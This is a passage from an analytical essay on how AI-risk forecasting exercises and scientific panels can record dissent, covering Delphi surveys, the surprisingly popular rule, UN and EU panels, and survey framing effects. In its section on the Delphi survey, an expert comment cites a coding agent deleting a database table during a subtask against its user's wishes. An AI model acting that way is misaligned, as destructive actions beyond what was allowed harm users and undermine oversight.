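Finding 250 candidate cruxes and moderating 35 calls took a lot of human work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI in a collaboration between scientists on opposite sides of a dispute in psychology. For disputes about AI forecasts, a language model could draft each side's case for the other to correct, propose cruxes and check whether conditional forecasts are arithmetically consistent. The consistency checks are the safest of these uses, because anyone can verify them.

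Using a model to suggest cruxes is riskier, because a single model working for both sides would bring the same blind spots to each. The two sides could use models from different developers, but competing models make similar errors, so this would probably help only partly. Either side should also be able to reject any question a model proposes. The organiser should record the reason, because rejected questions may reveal differences in the two sides' assumptions more clearly than accepted ones do.

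## Minority reports and the publication of disagreement

Two sides may still disagree after finding their cruxes, and someone then has to decide how to publish the result. Suppose ten experts forecast whether an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause more than $100 billion of damage by 2030. Five say 5 percent and five say 60 percent. The mean and median are both 32.5 percent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 22 percent, but none of the experts holds either view.

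The average, 32.5 percent, is still the right figure for a minister to plan on if she thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. If a precaution costs $20 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, she should buy it, because the expected loss without it is $32.5 billion.

She could do better by first finding out which camp is right. She would then pay $20 billion for the precaution if it is the 60 percent camp, and skip it and accept an expected loss of $5 billion if it is the 5 percent camp. Her average cost would fall from $20 billion to $12.5 billion, so settling the dispute is worth up to $7.5 billion to her. If all ten experts had said 32.5 percent, there would be no dispute to settle. A minister who sees only the mean can't tell these two situations apart, so she doesn't know whether more research is worth paying for.

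### Four ways to record disagreement

The simplest way to record disagreement is to report the spread of the answers, such as their range or standard deviation. The ten cyberattack forecasts range from 5 to 60 percent. But ten experts who said 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 55 and 60 percent would have the same range and mean, even though most of their forecasts would be in the middle.

A histogram of the first panel's answers shows two groups of similar estimates, but not whether the experts in each group agree on anything besides the number. Of the five experts at 60 percent, three might fear criminals with better tools and two might fear AI systems that act without instructions, which would call for different precautions.

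A note of reservation records that a named member does not accept a particular finding. The member doesn't have to give reasons, so readers may have no argument to test.

A minority report gives an alternative finding with its reasons. The experts at 60 percent might write that they reject the lower figure because AI systems can now find software flaws faster than companies can repair them. They could cite their evidence and say what they would need to see by the end of 2028 to lower their estimate below 20 percent. The other five could then reply. A minority report takes much more work than a histogram, but it is the only one of the four records from which the minister can learn what to investigate.

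### How a Delphi survey loses dissent

Many organisers use Delphi surveys to reach a consensus, but the feedback between rounds can produce one without any new evidence. Suppose the facilitator shows the cyberattack panel only its median forecast, and everyone moves halfway towards it in each new round. After two revisions the camps are at about 26 and 39 percent, and the gap between them has shrunk from 55 points to about 14.

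Dissent can also shrink because dissenters drop out. If 30 of 100 experts dissent in the first round, and half of the dissenters and a tenth of the others then leave, the dissenting share falls from 30 to 19 percent even though nobody has changed their mind. An organiser can detect this by comparing the first-round answers of the people who stayed and the people who left.

Several changes help a Delphi survey preserve dissent. The facilitator can show the full distribution of answers instead of the median, and can ask everyone, not only the outliers, to give reasons, so that participants can't avoid explaining themselves by moving toward the middle. The survey can end when the answers stop changing, whether or not they agree, which makes two stable camps an acceptable result. In a final round, each camp can write a statement of its view for the other to answer.

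These changes require experts to spend longer on each answer, and the members of a cluster of two or three people may be easy to identify from their arguments. The facilitator also has to decide where one cluster ends and another begins, which is a matter of judgement when the answers are spread out.

### A Delphi survey of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, run by a team that included researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

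The survey covered 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy, weapons and the concentration of power. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that could occur over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

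Experts did this once for a "business as usual" scenario, with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. They also rated, on five-point scales, how vulnerable various groups and industries were and how responsible each group was for dealing with each risk.

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms, one another's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments written by a language model. A summary could easily obscure a minority view, but the experts could also read the original comments. Some answered each other. After one summary mentioned experts who thought that AI could not pursue its own goals, another expert replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes a database table while working on a subtask, which conflicts with what its user wants whether or not anyone calls it a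 goal.

Under business as usual, the experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, it stayed above 10 percent for five of them and was at least 5 percent for all 24.

### What the averages leave out

The mean can reach 10 percent even if most experts thought the risk was lower. If four-fifths of them said 3 percent and the rest said 40 percent, the mean would be 10.4 percent, and the risk would count towards the 18.

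The published figures suggest that opinions did vary this much. For "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could lead to mass harm, the mean was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval describes uncertainty about the mean, though readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. About 120 experts rated this risk, so the interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Since answers can't be below zero, a standard deviation larger than the mean requires many low answers and a smaller number of very high ones.

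Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails, where experts "diverge sharply" over the probability of catastrophe. They published average distributions for severity rather than declaring a consensus, and made their data public so anyone can look for clusters.

They did use a consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90 percent of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent had to be exactly on it. Their supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent, and their chart captions mention only the first condition. If 100 experts rated a company's responsibility from 1 to 5, and 61 chose 5, 29 chose 4 and 10 chose 1, the result would count as a consensus even though a tenth of the panel chose the opposite end of the scale.

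Consensus was much more common at the extremes. Of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent reached consensus, compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The second condition may explain some of this difference. A median of 5 on a five-point scale requires at least half of the answers to be 5, so such an item has almost met the condition already. An item with a median of 3 may have far fewer answers at 3.

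### Reasons without a count

The supplement includes three to five comments on each risk. One expert rejects the "consensus view" that AI model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities, arguing that this responsibility belongs to whoever deploys a system, since nobody expects a system to secure itself. Another compares AI to a knife and argues that making a general-purpose tool harmless would also make it useless, so its users should bear more of the responsibility.

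These comments partly resemble a minority report, because they name a finding and give reasons for rejecting it. But readers can't tell how many experts agreed with them, and the majority doesn't reply. Saeri and colleagues chose comments partly because they reflected a pattern among several experts. This is a sensible way to represent a panel, but it makes a point that only one expert noticed less likely to be included.

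Many of the paper's 188 authors were also members of the panel. Their ratings were anonymous, but their names are on the title page, so a reader might assume that each of them accepts the main findings. A short list of which authors rejected which findings would correct this impression, if those authors were willing to give up their anonymity.

Saeri and colleagues regard disputes about vulnerability as largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. They regard disputes about responsibility as largely normative, because these depend on how people think blame should be shared between, say, a company that builds a model and one that supplies its computing power. Dissenters who write a minority report about vulnerability should specify what evidence would settle the matter. If they disagree about responsibility, they should state the value judgement behind their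 position, since no measurement will settle the dispute.

Who counts as the minority also depends on whom the organisers recruit, so a sceptic who is an outlier on one panel might be typical of another. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and 79 percent of their panel came from Europe or North America.

### A rule that can favour the minority

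Sometimes the minority is right because it knows something the majority doesn't. In 2017 Prelec and colleagues proposed a way to detect this, called the "surprisingly popular" rule. The organiser asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) reports that most people in real crowds often say yes. In its worked figures, 60 percent say yes and expect 90 percent of people to agree with them. The other 40 percent say no but expect 60 percent to say yes, because they know that the mistake is common. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore

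0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent

Only 60 percent say "yes", which is less than predicted. The rule selects "no" because 40 percent chose it, compared with a predicted 22 percent.

A short argument shows why this works. Let a be the share of people who would say yes if "yes" were true, and b the share who would say it if "yes" were false, with a larger than b. Suppose everyone knows a and b but not which case they are in. Each person's prediction is then a weighted average of the two, and the mean prediction is

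b + q × (a − b)

where q is the average probability that people give to "yes" being true. If "yes" is false, the actual share is b, which is below the mean prediction. If "yes" is true, the actual share is a, which is above it. Either way, in a large crowd the correct answer is the one that beats its prediction, even when most people get the question wrong.

The rule has had some success with forecasts. *Incorporating Surprisingly Popular Algorithm and Euclidean Distance-based Adaptive Topology into PSO* (2021) cites a 2018 test in which the rule predicted the winners of American football games better than many media commentators did. But commentators are a fairly low standard, and football games are frequent and similar, so people can learn what others tend to think about them.

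### Where the rule fails for AI

Nobody knows a or b for a question such as whether AGI will arrive by 2035. They would need to know roughly how many experts would say yes now if AGI were going to arrive by then, and how many would say yes if it were not. People can guess a and b for a question about the capital of Pennsylvania because they know how mistakes about state capitals spread, but they have no comparable experience of AGI.

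Without that knowledge, the rule can select a minority view just because others underestimate how many people hold it. Suppose 10 percent of a population believes in a hoax and knows that its share is 10 percent, while the other 90 percent think that only 2 percent believe it. The average prediction is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 percent. Actual belief is higher than that, so the rule selects the hoax. The rule could select the view of a close-knit group of AI forecasters for the same reason if outsiders underestimate the group's size, whether the group expects AGI very soon or never.

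*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the rule also assumes people answer honestly, and proposes a mechanism for when they don't. Suppose that in the Philadelphia example, 21 out of 100 people say yes, want "yes" to win, and falsely predict that nobody else will say yes. The average prediction then falls from 78 to about 59 percent, below the actual 60, so the rule wrongly picks "yes". An AI company with staff on a panel could have a reason to try this.

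The rule in its original form is impractical for rankings because each person must predict how common every possible answer will be, and there are about 6 × 10²³ ways to rank the 24 risks in the Delphi survey. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* looks for less demanding versions.

For open questions about AI, an organiser could therefore use the rule to decide whom to ask for a minority report, but should not use it to choose the answer. If 30 percent of a panel gives an unusual answer and the others expected only 10 percent to do so, the majority has underestimated how many colleagues disagree and may not have heard their reasons. The organiser has to ask panellists to predict each other's answers in the first round, because after that everyone has seen the histogram.

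### The UN's scientific panel

Official assessments of AI need rules for dissent more than surveys do, because governments may treat an assessment's findings as settled. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals and not as representatives of governments. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) in July.

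The panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In its disclaimer, it calls the report a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This is an honest way to present a report that 40 people wrote together, but readers learn little from it about where the members disagreed.

Suppose the report had 200 findings and each of the 40 members rejected ten of them. The 400 rejections might be spread evenly, with two members against each finding, or they might all fall on the same 20 findings, each rejected by half of the panel. The disclaimer would be accurate in both cases, but in the second a government would need to know which 20 findings were disputed.

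A week after the panel published its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel for smoothing over its disagreements. They want it to publish how it makes decisions when members disagree, what counts as a consensus and how it treats minority positions. Where there is no consensus, they want it to present the competing views and the basis for each. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

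They also suspect that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the research interests of its most prominent members. They say readers can't tell whether the panel gave these topics priority for good reasons or because of who was on it, though they don't question those members' integrity. Yoshua Bengio, one of the two chairs, is also the lead author of the International AI Safety Report, another official assessment, so agreement between the two reports would not be fully independent confirmation.

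Governments are partly to blame for the missing procedure. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that did not outline how the panel's rules of procedure should be drawn up. The panel also had little time, since it first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. It could still adopt rules for dissent before its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

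The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so members who disagree with one another can publish their disagreement without needing a government's consent.

### Votes and footnotes

In April 2025, before the panel existed, three researchers linked to Oxford proposed a different design for it (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*). A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write an annual report by consensus, and a council of 40 governments would then review it. Any government could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes.

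Only governments can use the footnotes, not the experts who write the report. An expert who disagrees has to rely on a norm that the report will include "all credible positions". This could work well, but the committee would have to decide by consensus which positions are credible. An expert whose view the others found absurd would have to accept that it was left out or hold up the whole report.

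Morse and colleagues would also create two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society. Each could add footnotes to the report, but only if its members approved them unanimously, so a single member could keep the others' dissent out of the footnotes.

Morse and colleagues compare the governments' footnotes to reservations in treaties, which let a country sign without accepting every paragraph. The footnotes likewise help to get a report published on time, with the support of governments that object to parts of it. They are less useful to a reader who wants to know whether an objection is correct, because a government doesn't have to support its footnote with evidence.

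The European Union also has a scientific panel, which advises on its AI Act. Under the EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with its secretariat. The rules must cover voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. This saves time, but it doesn't show whether a silent member agreed or was too busy to respond.

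| Body | Who settles the text | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Its 40 members, by "broad consensus" | Remain a member without endorsing every point |
| Oxford proposal | Experts by consensus, then governments by two-thirds | Governments can add footnotes, while experts rely on a norm of including credible views |
| EU scientific panel | Its members, under voting rules they adopt | Vote against, or object before a deadline |
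| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Governments, line by line, for the summary | Governments can object to a line until its wording changes |

None of the four arrangements in the table guarantees an individual scientist the right to publish a reasoned minority report alongside the main findings. The UN panel could introduce this right most easily, because it already has a mandate to document disagreements and doesn't need governments to approve its text.

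### Does consensus hide extreme outcomes?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for such bodies. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) describe how scientists write its assessments and the 195 participating governments then approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line. Velasco and colleagues credit this process with building political support for the findings, which became the scientific basis of the Paris Agreement. They also warn that the process is slow and that governments may influence what a summary emphasises or softens.

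Some people have long worried that the IPCC's need for consensus removes the extremes. Suppose three of ten authors think that an ice sheet could collapse this century and seven do not. If everyone must agree on the text, it can neither call collapse a serious possibility nor rule it out, so the easiest solution is to leave the subject out. Readers may then take the omission as reassurance, although three of the ten authors were worried.

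Line-by-line approval could make this worse, because a government that expects an extreme outcome to be used to justify expensive policies has a reason to object to the sentence describing it. But a government vulnerable to that outcome has a reason to insist on including the sentence, so the bias need not always run in one direction.

Defenders of consensus can reasonably reply that an extreme outcome may be missing from a summary because the evidence for it is poor, and that politicians find it harder to dismiss a text that their own officials approved. The full assessment can also include possibilities that the summary omits, but many officials will read only the summary. Researchers could test the criticism by listing every outcome given less than a 10 percent chance in the chapters, then counting how many appear in the summary and how many of the omissions made the future look safer.

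The problem is likely to be at least as serious for AI. The experts in the Delphi survey disagreed most about catastrophic harm, so publishing only what everyone accepts would remove the part of the forecast that matters most for preventing disasters. An assessment can avoid this by reporting the disagreement as a finding. People who disagree about the risk can all approve a sentence such as "members' estimates of this risk ranged from 0.1 to 20 percent, and we could not agree on a narrower range."

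### False balance

A report that gives equal space to 38 members and to two dissenters makes the panel look evenly divided. This false balance is probably the most common objection to publishing dissent. Companies and governments that dislike a finding can cite the apparent controversy as a reason to do nothing.

The simplest remedy is to print the numbers. "Two of the 40 members disagree" makes it much harder to mistake the dissenters for half of the panel. A panel can also set a threshold, such as publishing a full minority report if at least four of its 40 members sign it and limiting smaller groups to a one-sentence reservation.

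Requiring a minimum number of signatures would exclude some of the most valuable dissent, though. The few researchers who still believed that bacteria caused ulcers might not have found three colleagues on an official panel to sign with them. A better rule would let one member publish a full report if it cites evidence that the main text omits or contains a prediction that others can check. Members whose reports do neither would need others to sign with them.

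Signatures, like forecasts, count for less when they are based on the same evidence, so the panel can ask the signatories where their evidence comes from.

### Strategic dissent

Some members may dissent for reasons other than the evidence. A member whose employer would be embarrassed by a sentence might threaten to withhold agreement until the others weaken it. This threat works best when the panel needs unanimity and has no other way to record disagreement. If members can publish minority reports, the majority can keep its sentence and invite the objector to explain publicly what is wrong with it. A right to dissent can therefore strengthen the main text as well as protect the minority.

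A panel member may dissent often in the hope of being right occasionally. If someone files ten minority reports, each with an independent 10 percent chance of proving correct, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That person can then cite the success and ignore the failures. A panel can discourage this by requiring a probability with each dissenting forecast, keeping every forecast on record and scoring them all once the outcomes are known.

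Anonymity protects junior dissenters, but it also protects careless ones, because readers can't follow a dissenter's record from one report to the next. An organiser could give each member a permanent code name, so that readers can follow the record without learning the member's identity. On a small panel, colleagues might still guess it.

Requiring reasons helps against both kinds of strategy, because bad reasons are easier to expose than a bare vote. It doesn't eliminate them, since a clever advocate can argue plausibly for almost anything. A stronger requirement is to state a test in advance. Suppose the cyberattack experts at 60 percent give a 50 percent chance of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage by the end of 2027, and the experts at 5 percent give it a 5 percent chance. A reader who initially trusted the two camps equally should give the higher camp a weight of 91 percent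 if such an attack happens and 34 percent if it doesn't.

### Selective quotation

People can also quote a minority report as if it were the main finding. A company might cite two dissenters who think its products are safe and leave out the other 38 members. The panel can reduce this risk by opening each minority report with the number of members who support it, followed immediately by the majority's answer. Someone who wants to mislead can still cut these out, but anyone who checks the original will notice.

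Main findings are just as easy to misuse. A journalist who reads that 18 AI risks each have at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe might treat them as independent and calculate an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference because they did not ask for the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

Tucker and colleagues, critics who want more openness, misquote the UN panel as saying that "no member endorses every point". In its disclaimer, the panel says only that no member is expected to endorse every point, which would be true even if all 40 did. The panel could have prevented the confusion by reporting how many members endorsed every point.

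Dissenters whose views are left out of a report can publish their own articles, where they choose the emphasis and readers see their case without the majority's reply. The risk of selective quotation is therefore a better argument for presenting dissent carefully than for omitting it.

### Disagreement about what the question means

Saeri and colleagues left one of the Delphi survey's risks, AI welfare, out of their main charts. AI welfare is the possibility that AI systems could themselves suffer harm. The scale described harm to people, institutions and the environment, and experts were told to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems where appropriate. Many found this difficult. When rating responsibility, some experts considered harm to AI systems and others considered harm to humans.

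The ratings for AI welfare risk were low, but Saeri and colleagues caution against concluding that the experts thought the risk unimportant. They put the numbers in the supplement rather than the main text, along with the experts' comments. One expert who had published on the subject thought it extremely unlikely that current methods would create conscious systems. Another named the neglect of AI welfare as one of the three most serious AI risks.

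Leaving the ratings out of the charts was probably better than publishing an average of answers to different questions. A minority report would not have solved the problem either, because the experts had no agreed question to disagree about. They needed a way to say that the scale did not fit before they had to give a rating.

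## Participants who can reject the framing

An expert who thinks a survey question is badly framed can usually only answer it anyway or leave it blank, and either way the organiser doesn't learn what is wrong with it. This is a serious gap because a question's wording can change AI forecasts more than years of AI news do.

### Two wordings, at least 56 years apart

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking in two ways when machines will outperform people. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider feasibility,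 not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
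| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation of labour 122 years away. AI Impacts presents the newest survey round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Researchers answered it in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

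Between the first survey and the fourth, the date for every task moved 19 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the date by at least 56 years in each of the four surveys.

If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, the two wordings describe the same milestone, or nearly so, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labour then can't come later than the other milestone. The two milestones are distinct only if an occupation involves something beyond its tasks, such as deciding which task to do next, and even then a gap of several decades needs explaining.

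Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists, and the latest survey has not settled it. They suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, although the question's wording ruled this out.

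That last misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the survey's full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, an interpretation the wording was meant to exclude. AI Impacts could test the explanations by dropping the questions about particular jobs for a random half of respondents and seeing whether the date changes.

### Framing effects within one question

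Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer requested. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the probability of a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. It asks the other half for the years by which the probability will reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In 2023, the first group expected machines that outperform humans at every task in 34 years, and the second group expected them in 17. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

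The 2023 survey worded its question about extinction in three ways. The median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause was human inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the two groups' answers are inconsistent. The third wording limited the period to 100 years, and the median was again 5 percent.

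AI Impacts replies in its methodology *FAQ* that every respondent answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, and that all the versions produced similar medians. This is a fair defence of the claim that the typical respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance, but the choice between 5 and 10 percent still matters. Portfolio reports that the median for the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent in the 2024 survey, but a reader could have found the same increase within the 2023 survey by comparing different wordings.

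Other groups may be much more sensitive to wording than AI researchers, whose training may protect them somewhat. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

The choice of participants is also part of the framing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the general question before the event began. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, but the question and its answer format also differed slightly from the original, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recruitment.

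Surveys also miss people who reject their questions. About 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and 10 percent replied to the next survey. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. They could only compare characteristics they could observe, so they would not have detected someone who read the invitation, decided the subject was too speculative, and deleted it.

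### Refusing to put a number on extinction

The best-known objection to extinction probabilities is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They published it in 2024 and reposted it in 2026, when they thought such probabilities were influencing public debate more than ever.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom must justify the restriction to them.
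2. If the justification depends on a probability, somebody must be able to defend that probability to a sceptic, using past cases, a theory or personal judgement.
3. Past cases can't supply the number, because nothing like extinction from AI has happened.
4. No theory can supply it either.
5. A personal estimate without a validated method behind it may be only a guess.
6. So governments should not base policy on these probabilities.

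The first premise is about legitimacy and applies most strongly to costly measures that hurt some people more than others, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. A critic can reply that refusing to act also needs a justification. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion and would prevent a $1 trillion loss if a danger is real. On expected costs alone, the rule is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.2 percent. An official who rejects every estimate still has to decide, and if she turns the rule down because of its cost, she implies that the chance is below 0.2 percent. She can avoid that implication only by finding measures that are worth their cost even if the danger isn't real, or by giving weight to something besides expected loss, such as fairness.

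Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI risk differs only in degree from other forecasting problems in how well past cases apply. Even a car insurer has to decide which drivers are similar enough to count, and its risk estimate might vary by 20 percent with the choice. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends using past cases even for events as unusual as a Greek exit from the euro, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study gives them some support, since its two camps started from different historical comparisons and ended with median forecasts more than a hundred times apart.

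The premise about theory is hard to dispute. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk because they understand the physics and have a record of impacts, but AI forecasters have no equivalent. They can still use theory to find contradictions between forecasts and to choose tests of intermediate steps, but neither use produces a probability of extinction.

The fifth premise is weaker than it seems, because words have no validated method behind them either. When two ministers hear that AI poses "a serious risk", one may take it to mean 1 percent and the other 30 percent, and they may never discover that they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that, because most published probabilities come from a tested method, people give a number more authority than it deserves. Researchers could check this by giving officials the same warning with and without a number and asking how well supported they think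 it is.

The argument is convincing against treating a single figure as a measurement, but weaker against publishing a range of estimates with the reasons for each. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts in academic work or private decisions, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's long-running panel of AI experts, which he considers extremely valuable.

### Refusing AGI as the goal

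In 2025 Borhane Blili-Hamelin and others argued that AGI should not be the goal of AI research. Their argument can be put in six steps.

1. A shared goal can guide a field only if its members can tell which work brings it closer.
2. People use "AGI" for different achievements, which need different work.
3. So a field that adopts AGI as its goal seems to agree on what to build when it doesn't.
4. Choosing one definition means deciding what machines should do and for whom, which is partly a question of values.
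5. People outside the field have a stake in that choice but little say in it once everyone takes the goal for granted.
6. So researchers should pursue several specific goals and argue openly about which are worthwhile.

Medicine has done well with "health" as its goal, though nobody can define health exactly, and a defender of AGI can raise this as an objection to the first step. But medical researchers work towards narrower goals they can measure, such as survival after a heart attack, and this is close to the recommendation in the sixth step.

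An organiser can respond to the second step by fixing a definition, as Metaculus does for its questions. This removes the ambiguity from a forecast, but it doesn't show that the chosen definition is worth aiming for, and people who care about some other achievement will learn little from the answer.

Rejecting AGI as a goal because of one's values doesn't require rejecting it as a forecasting target. Companies are trying to build AGI whatever critics think, and a critic can forecast whether they will succeed, just as a pacifist can forecast a war. But the goal and the forecast are hard to keep entirely separate, because people can start treating a widely quoted forecast as a schedule, as the chip industry did with Moore's law.

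*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic AI researcher, notes that AI research has shown intelligence isn't exactly what people thought it was. That is a reason to distrust any single threshold for AGI. The paper also notes that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. A person who refuses to predict when AGI will arrive therefore still has to plan for very capable systems.

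An organiser can answer much of this objection by asking about specific abilities. The 2023 survey did so for 39 tasks. Its respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years and replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12. Such questions don't assume that all the abilities arrive together, and people can check each answer separately.

A reader who commented on AI Impacts' announcement of that survey rejected both of its main forecasting targets for a different reason. The reader thought AI could kill everyone before it could do every task or every occupation, so neither date would help predict when AI becomes dangerous. A single "no answer" option would not distinguish this objection, about what is worth forecasting, from Blili-Hamelin's, about what is worth building.

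### A ladder of powers

Exercises differ in how much they let a participant do about a bad question.

| Power | What the participant can do | What the organiser must do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Say what is wrong with the question | Keep the comment with the answer |
| Amend | Propose other wording before anyone answers | Adopt it, or give a reason for keeping the original |
| Add | Put a new outcome or scenario on the list | Have everyone consider it |
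| Decline | Refuse to answer and explain why | Publish the number of refusals and the reasons beside the result |
| Change the agenda | Replace the question, or put another before it | Let the group work on the new question |
| Stop | End the exercise | Announce that it ended, and why |

A participant who declines to answer a question differs from the author of a minority report, who accepts the question and gives a different answer. Declining lets everyone else continue, whereas changing the agenda or stopping the exercise affects the whole group. Players in most of the AI games described earlier have few of these powers, because they can't change the opening crisis.

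### Asked "when", not "whether"

Suppose a survey asks Priya, an AI researcher, what year AGI will arrive, and she doesn't want to name one. She may think that AGI will never arrive, that it isn't a single thing, or that nobody can know when it will arrive. The survey would need to give her a different way to respond for each of these objections.

If an expert is asked when AGI will arrive and thinks it never will, she needs to be able to add that outcome. Leaving her out would distort the result. Suppose 100 experts receive the question, 70 give a year, and 30 refuse because they don't expect AGI this century. The median of the 70 dates is about the 35th earliest, which might be 2040. With all 100 experts included, the median is about the 50th earliest date, which might be 2060. If 51 experts had refused, the panel would have no median date this century.

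A two-part question solves this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel first whether AGI will exist before 2100, and then, if so, when. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gives an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it arrives, a median year of 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). It reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, some time after 2050, so a headline giving 2050 as the experts' median would put the date too early.

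If a participant is asked when AGI will arrive but thinks AGI isn't one thing, answering "never" would misrepresent her view, because it accepts that there is something that could arrive. She needs to amend the question, perhaps by splitting it into questions about separate abilities. If the organiser refuses, she should decline to answer and have her reasons published.

A participant who thinks nobody can know when something will happen could record her uncertainty by spreading her probability over a very long period, but a reader might still take the middle of her range for a prediction. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* attributes academic researchers' caution about predictions to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising.

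Priya could also try to change the agenda. Sarma and colleagues do this when they say the policy question is how to prepare for a range of AI futures, not when AGI will arrive. Their question is more useful to a planner who can't wait for a date. But it has a frame too, because "preparing" suggests that governments respond to the future of AI rather than shape it. A citizen might prefer to ask which systems companies should be allowed to build.

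### Designs that give participants these powers

The Danish consensus conference gives lay people control over the questions. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the country's parliament, developed the method in the 1980s. Organisers recruit a panel of about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of the topic. The panel members meet for preparatory weekends, read background material, write the questions and help to choose the experts. At a public conference lasting several days, the experts answer and the panel questions them further. The panel then writes a report, in which the experts may correct only factual mistakes.

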